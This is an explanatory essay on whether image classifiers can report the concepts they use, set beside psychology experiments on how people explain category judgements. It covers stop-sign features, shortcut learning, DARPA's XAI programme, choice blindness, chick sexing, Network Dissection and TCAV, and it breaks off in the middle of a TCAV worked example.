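# Can image classifiers report the concepts they use? A comparison with how people explain category membership

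## What a person says about a stop sign, and what a classifier outputs

A stop sign requires drivers to come to a full halt before they enter an intersection. Most people who recognise one can also say something about why it counts as a stop sign. An image classifier, meaning a trained network that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, can recognise the sign too, but its output ends with the scores. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to get from such scores to an account a person can follow. For images that account usually comes in concepts: properties that a person could name and check in the picture, such as "octagonal" or "red". (Philosophers and psychologists often ask more of a concept, for instance that its owner can draw inferences with it.)

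A driver asked what makes something a stop sign will probably start with its visible features: it is red, with eight sides, a white border and the word STOP across the middle in white capitals. Snow may hide the word, or years of sun may fade the red to pink, but she will still call it a stop sign. She also knows what the sign is for, which a photograph of it doesn't show. And she can judge cases she has never met. She would probably say that a green one is still a stop sign, painted the wrong color. She would also count one lying in a warehouse, though nobody has to stop for it. Another driver might disagree about either case and have a decent reason.

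### The official sign

Her list of features matches the official one. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the design in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The caption in FHWA's *STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009) describes an octagon with a white border and the legend "STOP" in white on red. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for STOP signs and allows them no other shape. On ordinary roads, a STOP sign must measure at least 30 inches each way, or 36 where there are several lanes, and FHWA allows no second message on its face. The agency revised the manual in December 2025, but FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists no change to these rules.

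The manual classifies signs by function, not by looks. A STOP sign is a regulatory sign, meaning one that gives notice of a law, and it belongs wherever an approach to an intersection always requires a full stop. FHWA explains that shape and colour help road users recognise the classes of sign promptly. The octagon is recognisable even from behind, where drivers can't see the red or the word. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Stop sign*, this lets them know that oncoming traffic has to stop. Engineers should avoid mounting another sign on the back that extends past the STOP sign's edge.

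The questions about paint and warehouses have real counterparts. Some private properties in Hawaii use blue and green stop signs, according to AARoads Wiki's *Stop sign*, and the American sign was mostly black on yellow from 1924 to 1954, if the old Wikipedia article is right. The 1968 Vienna treaty on road signs permits a circular version as well as the octagon, as AARoads Wiki notes. FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023) counts something as a traffic control device only if its main purpose is to communicate with road users on a street or another way open to public travel, which a sign on a warehouse shelf is not currently doing. But the manual does not apply to parking areas either, and shoppers still call the red octagon at the end of a parking aisle a stop sign.

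Philosophers can argue about whether appearance or function makes something a stop sign. A driver can at least consider the question, using knowledge that isn't in the image. But the features she lists may not be the ones her visual system relied on, because people's reports about how they recognize things are often incomplete or wrong.

### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives a colour photograph as numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is 150,528 numbers. In a common design, each unit in the first layer of the network takes in a small patch, say three pixels by three, which makes 27 numbers. The unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The final value is the unit's activation. If the weights on the red values are positive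 and those on green and blue are negative, the activation will be large over red paint and zero over grass. If the weights are instead positive in the left column of the patch and negative in the right, the unit responds to a vertical edge.

The network repeats this at every position in the image, for many units. The next layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the first layer's activations, so its units can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet at the angle of an octagon's corner. Dozens of layers may follow. Newer designs combine information from distant parts of the image differently, but they also end with a list of activations, written as $h$.

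The last step turns that list into scores. Each category $c$ has its own weights $w_c$ and its own constant $b_c$, and its score is $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. A standard formula then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A toy classifier with three categories might score a photograph 5 for "stop sign", 2 for "yield sign" and 1 for "speed limit". The formula converts these scores to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, and the category with the largest one becomes the label.

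A training program sets the weights. It starts with roughly random weights and a large set of photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, it computes a penalty, usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. In the toy case, the penalty is 0.07 if the picture shows a stop sign and 3.07 if it shows a yield sign. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times.

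The penalty depends only on the probability the network gives to the right label. Two networks that give the same probabilities get the same penalty, even if one depends on the sign's eight sides and the other on a grey post that happened to stand under every stop sign in the training pictures. Researchers use the word "shortcut" for a cue, like the post, that predicts the category in the training images but isn't part of what people mean by it. No step in training requires or checks a reason, and an ordinary classifier has no output in which one could appear. The calculation also includes nothing about the sign's purpose, because it represents "stop sign" only as an arbitrary category number, such as 14.

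### Represented, used, reported

Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that the network detects octagons, that it uses them to classify stop signs, and that it can report using them.

A network represents "octagonal" if someone can read from its activations whether the image contains an octagon. To test this, a researcher could record the activations for pictures with and without octagons, then fit a simple rule that predicts from them whether a picture contains one. If the rule also works on new pictures, the concept can be read from the activations. Networks do seem to build representations of parts that people recognise. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes a 2020 study in which Chris Olah and colleagues could see a network combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head. AI Impacts still considers it an open question how far people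 could understand the concepts that networks learn.

One way to test whether the network uses "octagonal" is to edit a photograph of a stop sign, rounding off the corners until the sign is a disc and leaving the red and the lettering alone. If the score for "stop sign" collapses, the network was using the shape, assuming the edit changed nothing else that matters. If the score barely moves, the octagon may have been represented in the activations without affecting the score. But if the shape and the white letters on red are each enough for the answer, removing either one leaves the score high, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses neither. Ruling this out requires removing both together, or putting each back on its own.

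An ordinary classifier cannot output an explanation such as "because it has eight sides," even if its activations clearly represent the octagon and its answer depends heavily on it. An engineer can add a component that writes sentences, but someone then has to test whether those sentences are related to the classifier's score. A language component trained on enough descriptions of stop signs could write "octagonal" under any picture labeled "stop sign," including the one with the rounded corners.

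Much writing about explainable AI doesn't clearly distinguish a system's own report from an interpretation that somebody else makes using a tool. PyC Team's *The tale of the deep learning model that failed my driving exam* illustrates the difference with an invented story. Sarah, a teenager, and a driving model both take a driving test, and both stop at a green light for an ambulance. When the examiner asks Sarah why, she says she stopped because of the ambulance and would have crossed without it. To learn about the model, the examiner has to ask a friend who is an AI expert. The friend inspects the system and explains that it usually stops when a certain average activation exceeds 173, and that it would have crossed if one particular pixel had been a certain colour.

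Like Sarah's answer, the friend's gives a cause and what would have happened otherwise. The story's complaint is that nobody can make sense of the friend's answer, but besides the different vocabulary, it also came from the friend rather than the model. If the friend had said "because of the ambulance", that would have been a much better reading, but still not a report by the model. Similarly, a blood test can show that a patient is short of iron without the patient saying anything. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who tests activations for "octagonal" and "red" will learn about those two concepts and may never think to test for grey posts.

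### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation from any source is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

In Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*, computer scientist Kate Saenko gives one example of an explanation that is plausible but false, and another of one that is faithful but seems implausible. In the first, a machine labels a picture "dog" and, when asked why, cites the ears, the tail and the fur. This sounds right, but it is false if the network has learned that all white objects are dogs. In the second, a network outputs "woman" whenever there is a kitchen in view, because most of the kitchens in its training pictures had a woman in them. "Because there is a kitchen" would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but Saenko expects that people would call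 it terrible because they would have looked at the woman. They would be wrong to mark it down, since it accurately describes how a flawed classifier works.

Both cases are thought experiments, but they show a problem with the most natural way to test explanations, which is to ask people to rate them. For the classifier that depends on the grey post, people would give "it is red and has eight sides" the highest rating and "there is a post under it" a very low one. A better test would compare each explanation with the true one, but Saenko says nobody has the true one in a usable form. The full record of what the network did consists of millions of arithmetic operations, and people who try to guess a summary will probably just describe how they would have decided themselves. She says the same problem applies to people's explanations of their own choices, since she could rationalise her choice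 of shirt that morning without knowing what her brain had really done.

### What DARPA promised

Saenko did some of this work with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) programme did much to set the field's expectations. On its 2016 programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised that new machine-learning systems "will have the ability to explain their rationale". The programme manager's slides for prospective bidders that August, in Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, began with a puzzled user who asks the machine "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" With XAI, the same user thinks "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you".

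The standard illustration was a cat. The November 2017 version of the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) contrasted the output of the time, "This is a cat (p = .93)", with a future system that would justify the answer by citing the animal's fur, whiskers and claws. This explanation is plausible, but whether it would be faithful depends on facts about the classifier that are not in the slides. Cats at rest keep their claws sheathed, so in many photographs a system that cited claws would be repeating a general fact about cats rather than reporting something it had found in the image.

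DARPA planned three approaches. Some teams would modify deep networks to learn explainable features, and others would build models with a more interpretable structure. A third group would use "model induction", which treats the classifier as a black box and infers a simpler, explainable model of its behaviour. Model induction does not enable the classifier to explain itself, and Gunning acknowledged in an interview with AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the inferred model may not match the algorithm the classifier uses. DARPA also supported its case for the programme with a chart in which the most accurate methods were the least explainable, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. DARPA labelled the chart "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the positions on it, and the label still appeared in July 2021 slides by DARPA's Matt Turek (Turek,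 in *Explainable AI*).

Gunning's evaluation plan listed five things to measure: the user's satisfaction with the explanation, the user's mental model of the system, task performance, appropriate trust, and, for extra credit, the ability to find and correct errors. Satisfaction measures little besides how plausible the explanation is. The mental-model measure is more demanding because it includes whether users can predict what the system will do next, and a badly unfaithful explanation should make those predictions worse. But none of the five directly compares the explanation with what happened inside the model.

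Work on DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems, a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. When the programme ended four years later, its managers set out to review its failures and successes in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). They restated the goal as helping end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In the abstract, they credit the programme with research progress but do not claim that machine-learning systems had gained the ability to explain their rationale.

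## Experiments on how people explain what category a thing belongs to

DARPA's user wanted a machine to answer the question "Why did you do that?" Psychologists have been checking people's answers to that question for about fifty years. Some experimenters ask people to describe a whole category, while others ask them why they made a particular judgement. Someone who can describe birds well in general may still be wrong about how she recognised a particular bird.

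### Lists of features

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 psychology students to list the features of ordinary things. Each student got six words, such as "chair" or "apple", and had a minute and a half to list features for each. The words came from six broad categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with twenty members each. Two judges then removed features that were plainly false. They also credited a feature to other members of the category where students had not thought to list it.

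Hardly any features were true of all twenty members of a category, although some should have been if these categories had definitions. Four of the categories had one such feature each, and the other two had none. Three of those four features were also true of many things outside the category; for example, people can eat every fruit on the list, but they can also eat bread.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things one word covers may be related by family resemblance, like the members of a family. For example, if four things have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with the next, but no feature is common to all four. Rosch and Mervis turned family resemblance into a score. A feature gets one point for every member of the category that has it, and a member's score is the sum of its features' points. In the example, B, C and D get two points each and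 A and E get one, so BC and CD score 4 while AB and DE score 3. In real categories, the members that other people had rated as the best examples tended to have high scores. For furniture, people rated the chair and the sofa highest and the telephone lowest.

Rosch and Mervis connect this to cue validity, a measure of how strongly a feature points to one category rather than its rivals. If $n(f,c)$ is the number of times feature $f$ occurs with category $c$, then

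$$\text{validity}(f,c) = \frac{n(f,c)}{\sum_k n(f,k)}$$

where the sum runs over all the categories in play. Among American road signs, "octagonal" has a validity of 1 for stop signs, because FHWA reserves the shape for them. "Red" has a lower one, since yield signs are red too. This makes a stop sign unusually easy to explain. No agency keeps the definition of furniture, and people don't agree on where it ends. *Natural categories* (1978) describes 30 students who judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On items like bookends they disagreed with each other, and often with their own answers from the earlier session.

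The students in *Family Resemblances* saw only words, so their lists record general knowledge about chairs and apples. A driver's list for the stop sign could also record general knowledge, as could the mention of claws in DARPA's cat example.

### Stated rules and familiar looks

In *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, Brooks and Hannah (2006) first describe asking an undergraduate how she knows that an animal is a bird. She answered that a bird sings, flies and has feathers. They pointed out that an opera singer wearing a feather boa on an aeroplane meets all three conditions. The student found this picky and a bit stupid. She had meant birdlike singing, birdlike flying and feathers the animal had grown itself.

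A textbook rule for the skin disease lichen planus lists itchy, violet, polygonal bumps. But according to Brooks and Hannah, no experienced doctor would be comfortable giving that diagnosis for a bump shaped like a perfect hexagon. The bump has to be a particular kind of polygon that the textbook has no words for.

Brooks and Hannah distinguished informational features from instantiated ones. An informational feature is a broad description, such as "two legs", that fits many different-looking legs. An instantiated feature is the specific look of that feature in a particular category, such as a baby's two legs or a stork's. Because "two legs" fits every normal human and every normal bird, it is useful in conversation but poor for telling them apart. A glimpse of a baby's legs is enough to identify a human, but it would take an enormous list of such looks to cover all humans. Brooks and Hannah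 suspected that people state their rules in informational features but do much of their recognising with instantiated ones.

To test this, they invented two species of cartoon animal, bleebs and ramuses. A typical bleeb has a rounded head, a rounded body, stripes and two legs, and a typical ramus has an angular head, an angular body, dots and four legs. Most of the animals students learned from had one feature typical of the other species. For instance, some bleebs had four legs, but these were never drawn like a ramus's four legs.

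The 28 students then sorted new animals, each with three features of its own species and one of the other. For half of the students, every part of these animals had a new look. They sorted 79 percent correctly, going by the majority of features. For the other half, the part from the other species was an exact copy of one they had seen on that species during training. These students sorted 42 percent correctly. Guessing would have given them 50 percent, so the familiar-looking part outweighed the other three more often than not.

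When the students stated their rules afterwards, 19 of them listed two or three features with no method for combining them. A list like "striped, rounded, two legs" fits the new drawings as well as the old ones, so it can't explain the 37-point gap. But if a student privately thought of the bleeb's body as "tear-drop shaped", the new rounded bodies would have broken her rule. So in the next experiment Brooks and Hannah gave students the list of features at the start, in the experimenters' own words. The gap shrank to 10 points (91 percent against 81). In a further experiment, without the list, they varied the drawings of each part during training, since no two real goats have identical legs. Students got 80 percent of the all-new animals right and 55 percent of those with a familiar odd part.

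The lists did have some value as explanations, though. In one experiment, two different sets of three features predicted the species equally well, and the experimenter told each student about only one set. When an animal had a familiar part from the wrong species, students were 73 percent correct if the experimenter had named that kind of part and 95 percent correct if he hadn't. So a list can indicate fairly well which parts a person looks at, even if it leaves out what she needs to see there. By the standard of faithfulness, the bird student's answer was incomplete rather than false.

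In another experiment in the series, students gave reasons that are harder to defend. The test animals had ambiguous parts, such as markings that could pass for stripes or dots, and one clear part, such as a head. Each animal appeared twice, once with a bleeb-like head and once with a ramus-like one, and students later pointed out the features that supported each answer. Some cited the ambiguous legs as evidence for both "bleeb" and "ramus", even though the legs were identical in the two pictures and so cannot explain why the answer changed. With heads they knew from training, 43 percent of students reinterpreted at least one part in this way, compared with 24 percent with new heads of the same general shape.

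Hannah and Brooks, in *Featuring familiarity*, then tested whether a familiar part distracts people from the other evidence or is given more weight. When a misleading part led a student to the wrong species, they had the student describe the parts that pointed to the correct one, then asked again. Students whose stated rule included a method of counting, such as "at least two of these three", mostly changed their answer. Students who had given only a list mostly kept theirs, even though they had just described the evidence against it. So the form of a person's rule can indicate how they decide, even when its content is incomplete.

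These results don't show that people are bad at recognising things. Brooks and Hannah made a familiar part conflict with all the others for the experiment, and they stress that the two kinds of evidence nearly always agree in ordinary life. A goat's legs look like other goats' legs and not much like a cow's. On their account, everyday rules serve to direct a learner's attention. Someone who had never seen a bird would do well to attend to the flying and the feathers, and would soon learn the other features without being told.

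### Definitions made up on the spot

People also tend to believe that everyday categories are easy to define. Of 25 psychology students, 16 thought they could find a feature that would always identify a dog, and 22 thought they could find one for a bottle. They then had to say whether their features applied to Chihuahuas and greyhounds but not to wolves and foxes, with similar lists for bottles, tables and trees. Afterward, only six of the 25 still defended any of their features for any category.

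Someone can handle dogs and bottles for twenty years without noticing this, perhaps because people attend to what they can do with a thing and hardly ever to how they identify it. If they identify it easily, they have no reason to examine how they do it.

Twenty-four students at McMaster University learned about two made-up species, bleebs and ramuses, by using them as pieces in a board game. Bleebs moved diagonally, like bishops in chess, and ramuses moved along rows and columns, like rooks. The students had to work out which animal could reach the finish in fewer moves, so they had to tell the species apart without deliberately studying the differences. At the end, 21 of the 24 named a physical feature and wrongly said that every bleeb and no ramus had it. Anyone who relied on one such feature would have misidentified a fifth of the animals in the final round, but the players misidentified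 only about 3 percent. In a comparison group whose only task was to look for a rule, three of 24 students made the same mistake, and five found a subtle feature that worked.

The players' explanations were plausible and sincere but false. Their record in the game rules out the reason they gave. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely explain their own behaviour but do not describe its cause. When the experimenter asked the players whether they had been working on their rule during the game, nine of the 24 said they had not.

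### Sexing chicks

Philosophers and psychologists often cite chick sexing as a skill nobody can put into words. Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, a month before a cockerel's comb appears. The sexer opens the chick's vent with his thumbs and looks for a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes one sexer on a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". He found similar stories about aircraft enthusiasts in wartime Britain, who could not tell army instructors how they knew one plane from another, and about bird-watchers, who use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them identify a bird too far off to show its markings.

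For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional chick sexers at length. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour by sex, look at each for less than half a second, and get more than 98 percent right. The five had needed about two and a half months on average to reach 95 percent accuracy, then two to six years to reach their best. These figures are probably sound, because hatcheries paid them for each chick they sorted correctly and kept careful records.

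Biederman had studied a published figure of chick genitals on and off for almost two decades without seeing any difference between the sexes. He and Shiffrar gave a copy to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulges outward and the female one is flat or hollow. Carlson looked at a sketch of this contrast and agreed.

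The instructions fit on a single sheet and took about a minute to read. Readers were told to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. In a male, this area looks round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. In a female, it looks pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flattish.

People with no experience of chicks judged the birds' sex in 18 pictures before and after reading an instruction sheet, and their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. The accuracy of a control group, who judged the pictures twice without the sheet, fell from 59 to 54 percent. Five professional chick sexers got 72 percent on the same pictures.

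The pictures came from a survey of rare and difficult types, and the professionals couldn't squeeze the bead to see how its shape changes, as they can with a live bird. The results therefore don't show that a minute of reading makes someone better at sexing chicks than a career does. If each type is weighted by how often it occurs in real flocks, the professionals' expected score is about 84 percent and the instructed novices' about 90. Neither figure is close to the professionals' record at work. The instruction sheet may also leave out much of what professionals know, such as how to classify the rarest types, which took them years to learn.

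The pattern of errors is better evidence of how the experts judge the pictures. Before the novices were instructed, the pictures they found hard correlated only weakly (0.21) with the ones the experts got wrong. After instruction the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 that Biederman and Shiffrar found when they split the experts at random into two groups and compared them. So the experts probably do rely heavily on the shape of the bead. This isn't proof, because some photographs make a hollow bead look rounded and could have fooled the experts in some other way. A more direct test would be to alter only the bead in a picture and see whether the experts' answers change.

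The sexers could explain more than their reputation suggests. Several told Biederman and Shiffrar that males were "round" and females "pointy". But they also spoke of matching birds to memorised "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had most of the explanation, but it was two visiting psychologists who put it together. In the driving exam story from the previous section, the psychologists are closer to the friend who inspects the model than to Sarah.

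Horsey thinks that skills of this kind rest on separate cues, even when they feel like a single glance. His best evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and showed the word "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes. This suggests that they had been turning the letters into sounds without knowing it, although most people have the impression that they recognise whole words at once. The bird-watchers don't entirely trust jizz. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wader whose jizz nobody recognised, and that turned out, when it landed nearby, to be a very common bird with no tail.

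### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people can't always explain their own judgements and, unlike chick sexers, mostly don't notice. They proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their account, people who are asked for a reason work one out from what their culture considers a good reason, or from a theory of their own, and feel as if they are remembering what happened. Their paper has been cited thousands of times, and *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes its argument and what became of it.

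They accepted that such reasons can be right. A person who says she bought a coat because it was cheap may well be right, since people do buy coats for that reason, but an outsider could have guessed the same thing. So they proposed comparing the person who acted with observers who get only a general description of the situation. If she explains her behaviour no better than the observers do, there is no sign that she has inside information. Critics replied that too many other things can affect both sets of answers, and according to Johansson and colleagues, this line of experiments had stopped by the late 1980s.

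In 2005, Johansson and colleagues tested people in a situation where the reason they gave for a choice could not be the right one. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Participants caught no more than 26 percent of the swaps. In the follow-up, 80 people judged 15 pairs each, with four seconds per pair, and caught 27.5 percent.

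In the cases they missed, people explained a choice they hadn't made. One praised the woman's big eyes and shapely mouth, another her generous nose, and a third said she looked kind and resembled a good friend. The experimenters call this choice blindness. They compared 163 such reports with 228 reports about real choices, counting kinds of words and using a statistical method that places texts with similar vocabulary near each other. They found very few differences. In 2005, independent raters had already found the two sorts of report equally emotional, specific and certain.

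If someone says she chose a face for its nice mouth, but she had actually rejected that face, that mouth can't have been her reason. So people can give detailed, confident reasons that don't come from a true memory. It's less clear what this implies for the ordinary trials, where nobody swapped the photographs. If the false reports and the ordinary ones look the same, perhaps people make up both, which would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view. But people might also remember their reasons accurately in ordinary trials and make them up only when they get the wrong photograph. Comparing the vocabularies can't separate these possibilities, because true and false reports can use the same words and nobody knows the true reasons for the real choices.

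### Deciders and observers

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found a way to estimate the true reasons, and revived the comparison with observers. Their design works like this:

1. A participant, the decider, makes 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table describes each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The instructions ask her to pay attention to how she chooses but don't mention that she will have to report on it.
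2. She then reports how much each attribute mattered to her. She also reports whether she used any of three shortcuts: going by one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute she cared about, or noting only which home was better on each attribute and not by how much.
3. The researchers work out from the 100 choices which weights and which shortcuts fit them best.
4. They compare the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means that the decider knew exactly how her priorities compared, and 0 means that her report was no guide to them.
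5. A different participant, the observer, goes through the same 100 pairs and sees which home the decider took each time. The observer then answers the same questions about the decider, for a bonus that depends on accuracy. The deciders get no such bonus.

The fitting in the third step uses a standard model of choice. In its full version, home A has the value $V_A = \sum_i w_i x_{A,i}$, where $x_{A,i}$ is how good the home is on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. The probability of choosing A over B is

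$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the decider follows her own values. Suppose size has a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2, and that A is better by 0.5 on size and worse by 0.5 on the kitchen. Then A's value is higher by 0.3, and with $\beta = 5$ she takes A about 82 percent of the time. After 100 choices there are not many sets of weights that fit well. As a check, the researchers ran the procedure on simulated deciders whose weights they had set themselves, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

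The experiments had 1,144 participants, 723 as deciders and 421 as observers. The average correlation between a decider's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in an experiment on films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowers the correlations for homes only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. Deciders reported shortcuts less accurately. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

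The observers did worse than the deciders, although they had seen every choice and had money at stake. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the deciders' result for homes. Their average prediction of 0.44 was too low, apparently because they had accepted Nisbett and Wilson's view. The senior professors predicted 0.32 and were furthest off.

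The deciders' lead over the observers is a good reason to think that people have some inside information about their choices. Morris and colleagues are careful not to call it proof of introspection. A decider may have known for years that she hates small homes, and an observer can't know that about her. Against this, deciders with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate, and observers did no better with deciders of a similar background to their own. Accuracy also varied enormously, from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful had no advantage. For the purpose of judging explanations, it matters less where the information comes from. A report that names the right weights is faithful whether the decider remembered them or inferred them. (Nothing in the design requires the decider to be human, so researchers can put a model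 in her place.)

These results don't really contradict choice blindness. Morris and colleagues asked each person about a policy they had followed a hundred times, while Johansson and colleagues asked about a single choice that took four seconds. The tables of homes also made explaining easier, because they split each option into nine attributes and labelled them in plain words. Someone judging a face has to find the features and name them herself before she can report that they mattered, and an attribute that nobody has named for her may be much harder to notice.

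Both lines of work also concern preferences. There is no fact about which of two faces is more attractive, and how much each feature counts is largely up to the person deciding. A driver doesn't get to decide whether something is a stop sign, and she recognises it before she has had time to weigh its features. Someone might therefore know her own preferences very well, such as her taste in kitchens, and still have no idea how she recognises a shape such as an octagon.

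### Reports about visual categories

Direct tests on visual categories are harder to find, and the ones below are small or reported second-hand. Morgan, Zeithamova and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Multiple Memory Systems During Category Learning*, taught people to sort diagrams of defensive formations in American football into three categories. Two of the categories looked much alike, and the reliable way to tell them apart was to count the players on the front line. One had three and the other had four. The third category had six players in front and looked different enough that nobody needed to count.

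Ten people supplied usable data. In a questionnaire at the end, nine reported that they had counted players to separate the similar categories and had gone by overall appearance for the distinct one. The tenth reported memorising every diagram, which would not help with new ones. In a final test that mixed old and new formations, the group averaged 88 percent on the two similar categories, but the tenth person scored near chance on the new formations from those categories, as expected of someone who had memorised the old ones. Brain scans were also consistent with the reports. Frontal regions associated with deliberate reasoning were more active for the similar categories, and visual regions were more active for the distinct one, though the researchers treated this as a pilot and set a lenient statistical threshold.

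*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Little and McDaniel with a similar outcome. People learned to sort pairs of shapes, either by finding a rule about how the two shapes were related or by memorising the examples. Both methods worked during training. The experimenters then showed new pairs for which the rule and resemblance to the old examples gave different answers. People who said they had found a rule sorted by the rule, and those who said they had memorised the examples sorted by resemblance.

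So people can report correctly on how they sort pictures, at least in outline. Those who said "I counted the players" were describing a strategy they had deliberately looked for, with feedback after every attempt and nothing else to do. "I went by how it looked" is also accurate, but it doesn't mention any specific feature, much like bird-watchers' talk of a bird's "jizz", the overall impression it gives.

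A driver's knowledge of stop signs is probably more like what players learned in the board game. She learned them while attending to something else, such as crossing the road, and has hardly ever had trouble identifying one. The features she lists are true of stop signs, unlike the players' answers about bleebs. To find out whether she uses those features to identify a stop sign, an experimenter would have to test her much as researchers test a classifier, by rounding off the corners, removing the red, or covering the word, and seeing which change slows her down.

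## Measurements of concepts inside trained classifiers

An experimenter testing a driver can only watch what she does and listen to what she says. With a classifier, the experimenter can also read every activation for any photograph, or change one and see how the scores respond. But the activations have no labels. Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models, prefers to call such a model a glass box rather than a black box. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*.

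Researchers have several ways of labeling a classifier's activations with words. Some methods need a person to supply the concepts beforehand, while others look for patterns in the activations that a person names afterwards.

### Neurons and labelled regions

The simplest assumption is that one unit stands for one concept. Researchers often call a unit a neuron, as Feucht and Bau (2024) do in *Neuron Interpretation*. Network Dissection is a method by David Bau and colleagues for finding neurons that match concepts on a fixed list.

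Because a neuron repeats its calculation at every position in an image, its activations form a coarse map. Network Dissection marks the places where the activation is especially high. Meanwhile a separate program divides the same image into regions and labels them "sky", "door" or "airplane". The method then compares the two:

$$\text{overlap}(u,c) = \frac{|M_u \cap L_c|}{|M_u \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_u$ is the set of pixels where neuron $u$ is highly active, and $L_c$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$. If a neuron is highly active on 100 pixels, an airplane covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both sets, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. The neuron gets the label with the largest overlap.

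Bau and colleagues applied this to a network that classified scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". They found a neuron that matched airplanes, although the network's training labels didn't include airplanes. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) considers such findings evidence that networks learn relations between concepts. This network had apparently learned that airplanes are related to both airfields and hangars.

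A good overlap shows that a neuron represents a concept, but not that the network uses it. One way to check is to delete neurons and measure how much worse the network performs. When DeepMind (2018) did this, neurons that were easy to interpret were no more important than the confusing ones. Someone who studies only the neurons they can name may therefore miss much of what produces the score. Single neurons can have large effects in networks that generate images. *What One Neuron Knows* describes an experiment in which removing one "tree" neuron cut the number of trees in the output by 53.3 percent. The effect may be smaller in a classifier, which doesn't have to draw the trees and may have plenty of other evidence for the label.

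### Concepts chosen by the user

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018. The method lets users test for any concept they can illustrate, and it doesn't assume that a concept has its own neuron. To test for "red", a user collects pictures of red things and random pictures for comparison.

Each picture produces a list of activations in the layer the user wants to examine. If the layer has 500 neurons, the list is a point in a space with 500 dimensions. A simple program finds the flat boundary that best separates the red pictures from the random ones. The concept direction $v$ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the red side.

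The next step is to see whether movement in that direction raises the score for a category. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for photograph $x$, and let $z_c(h)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes from them for category $c$. The directional derivative is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{z_c(h(x) + \varepsilon v) - z_c(h(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla z_c(h(x)) \cdot v$$

It measures how fast the score rises when someone pushes the activations slightly towards "red". The TCAV score is the fraction of the category's photographs for which this number is positive:

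$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

where $X_c$ is a set of photographs of category $c$.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the layer has only two neurons. The activation $h_1$ is high for red paint and $h_2$ is high for corners. The rest of the network computes the stop-sign score as

$$z = 2\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - 6) - h_1 + 2h_2$$

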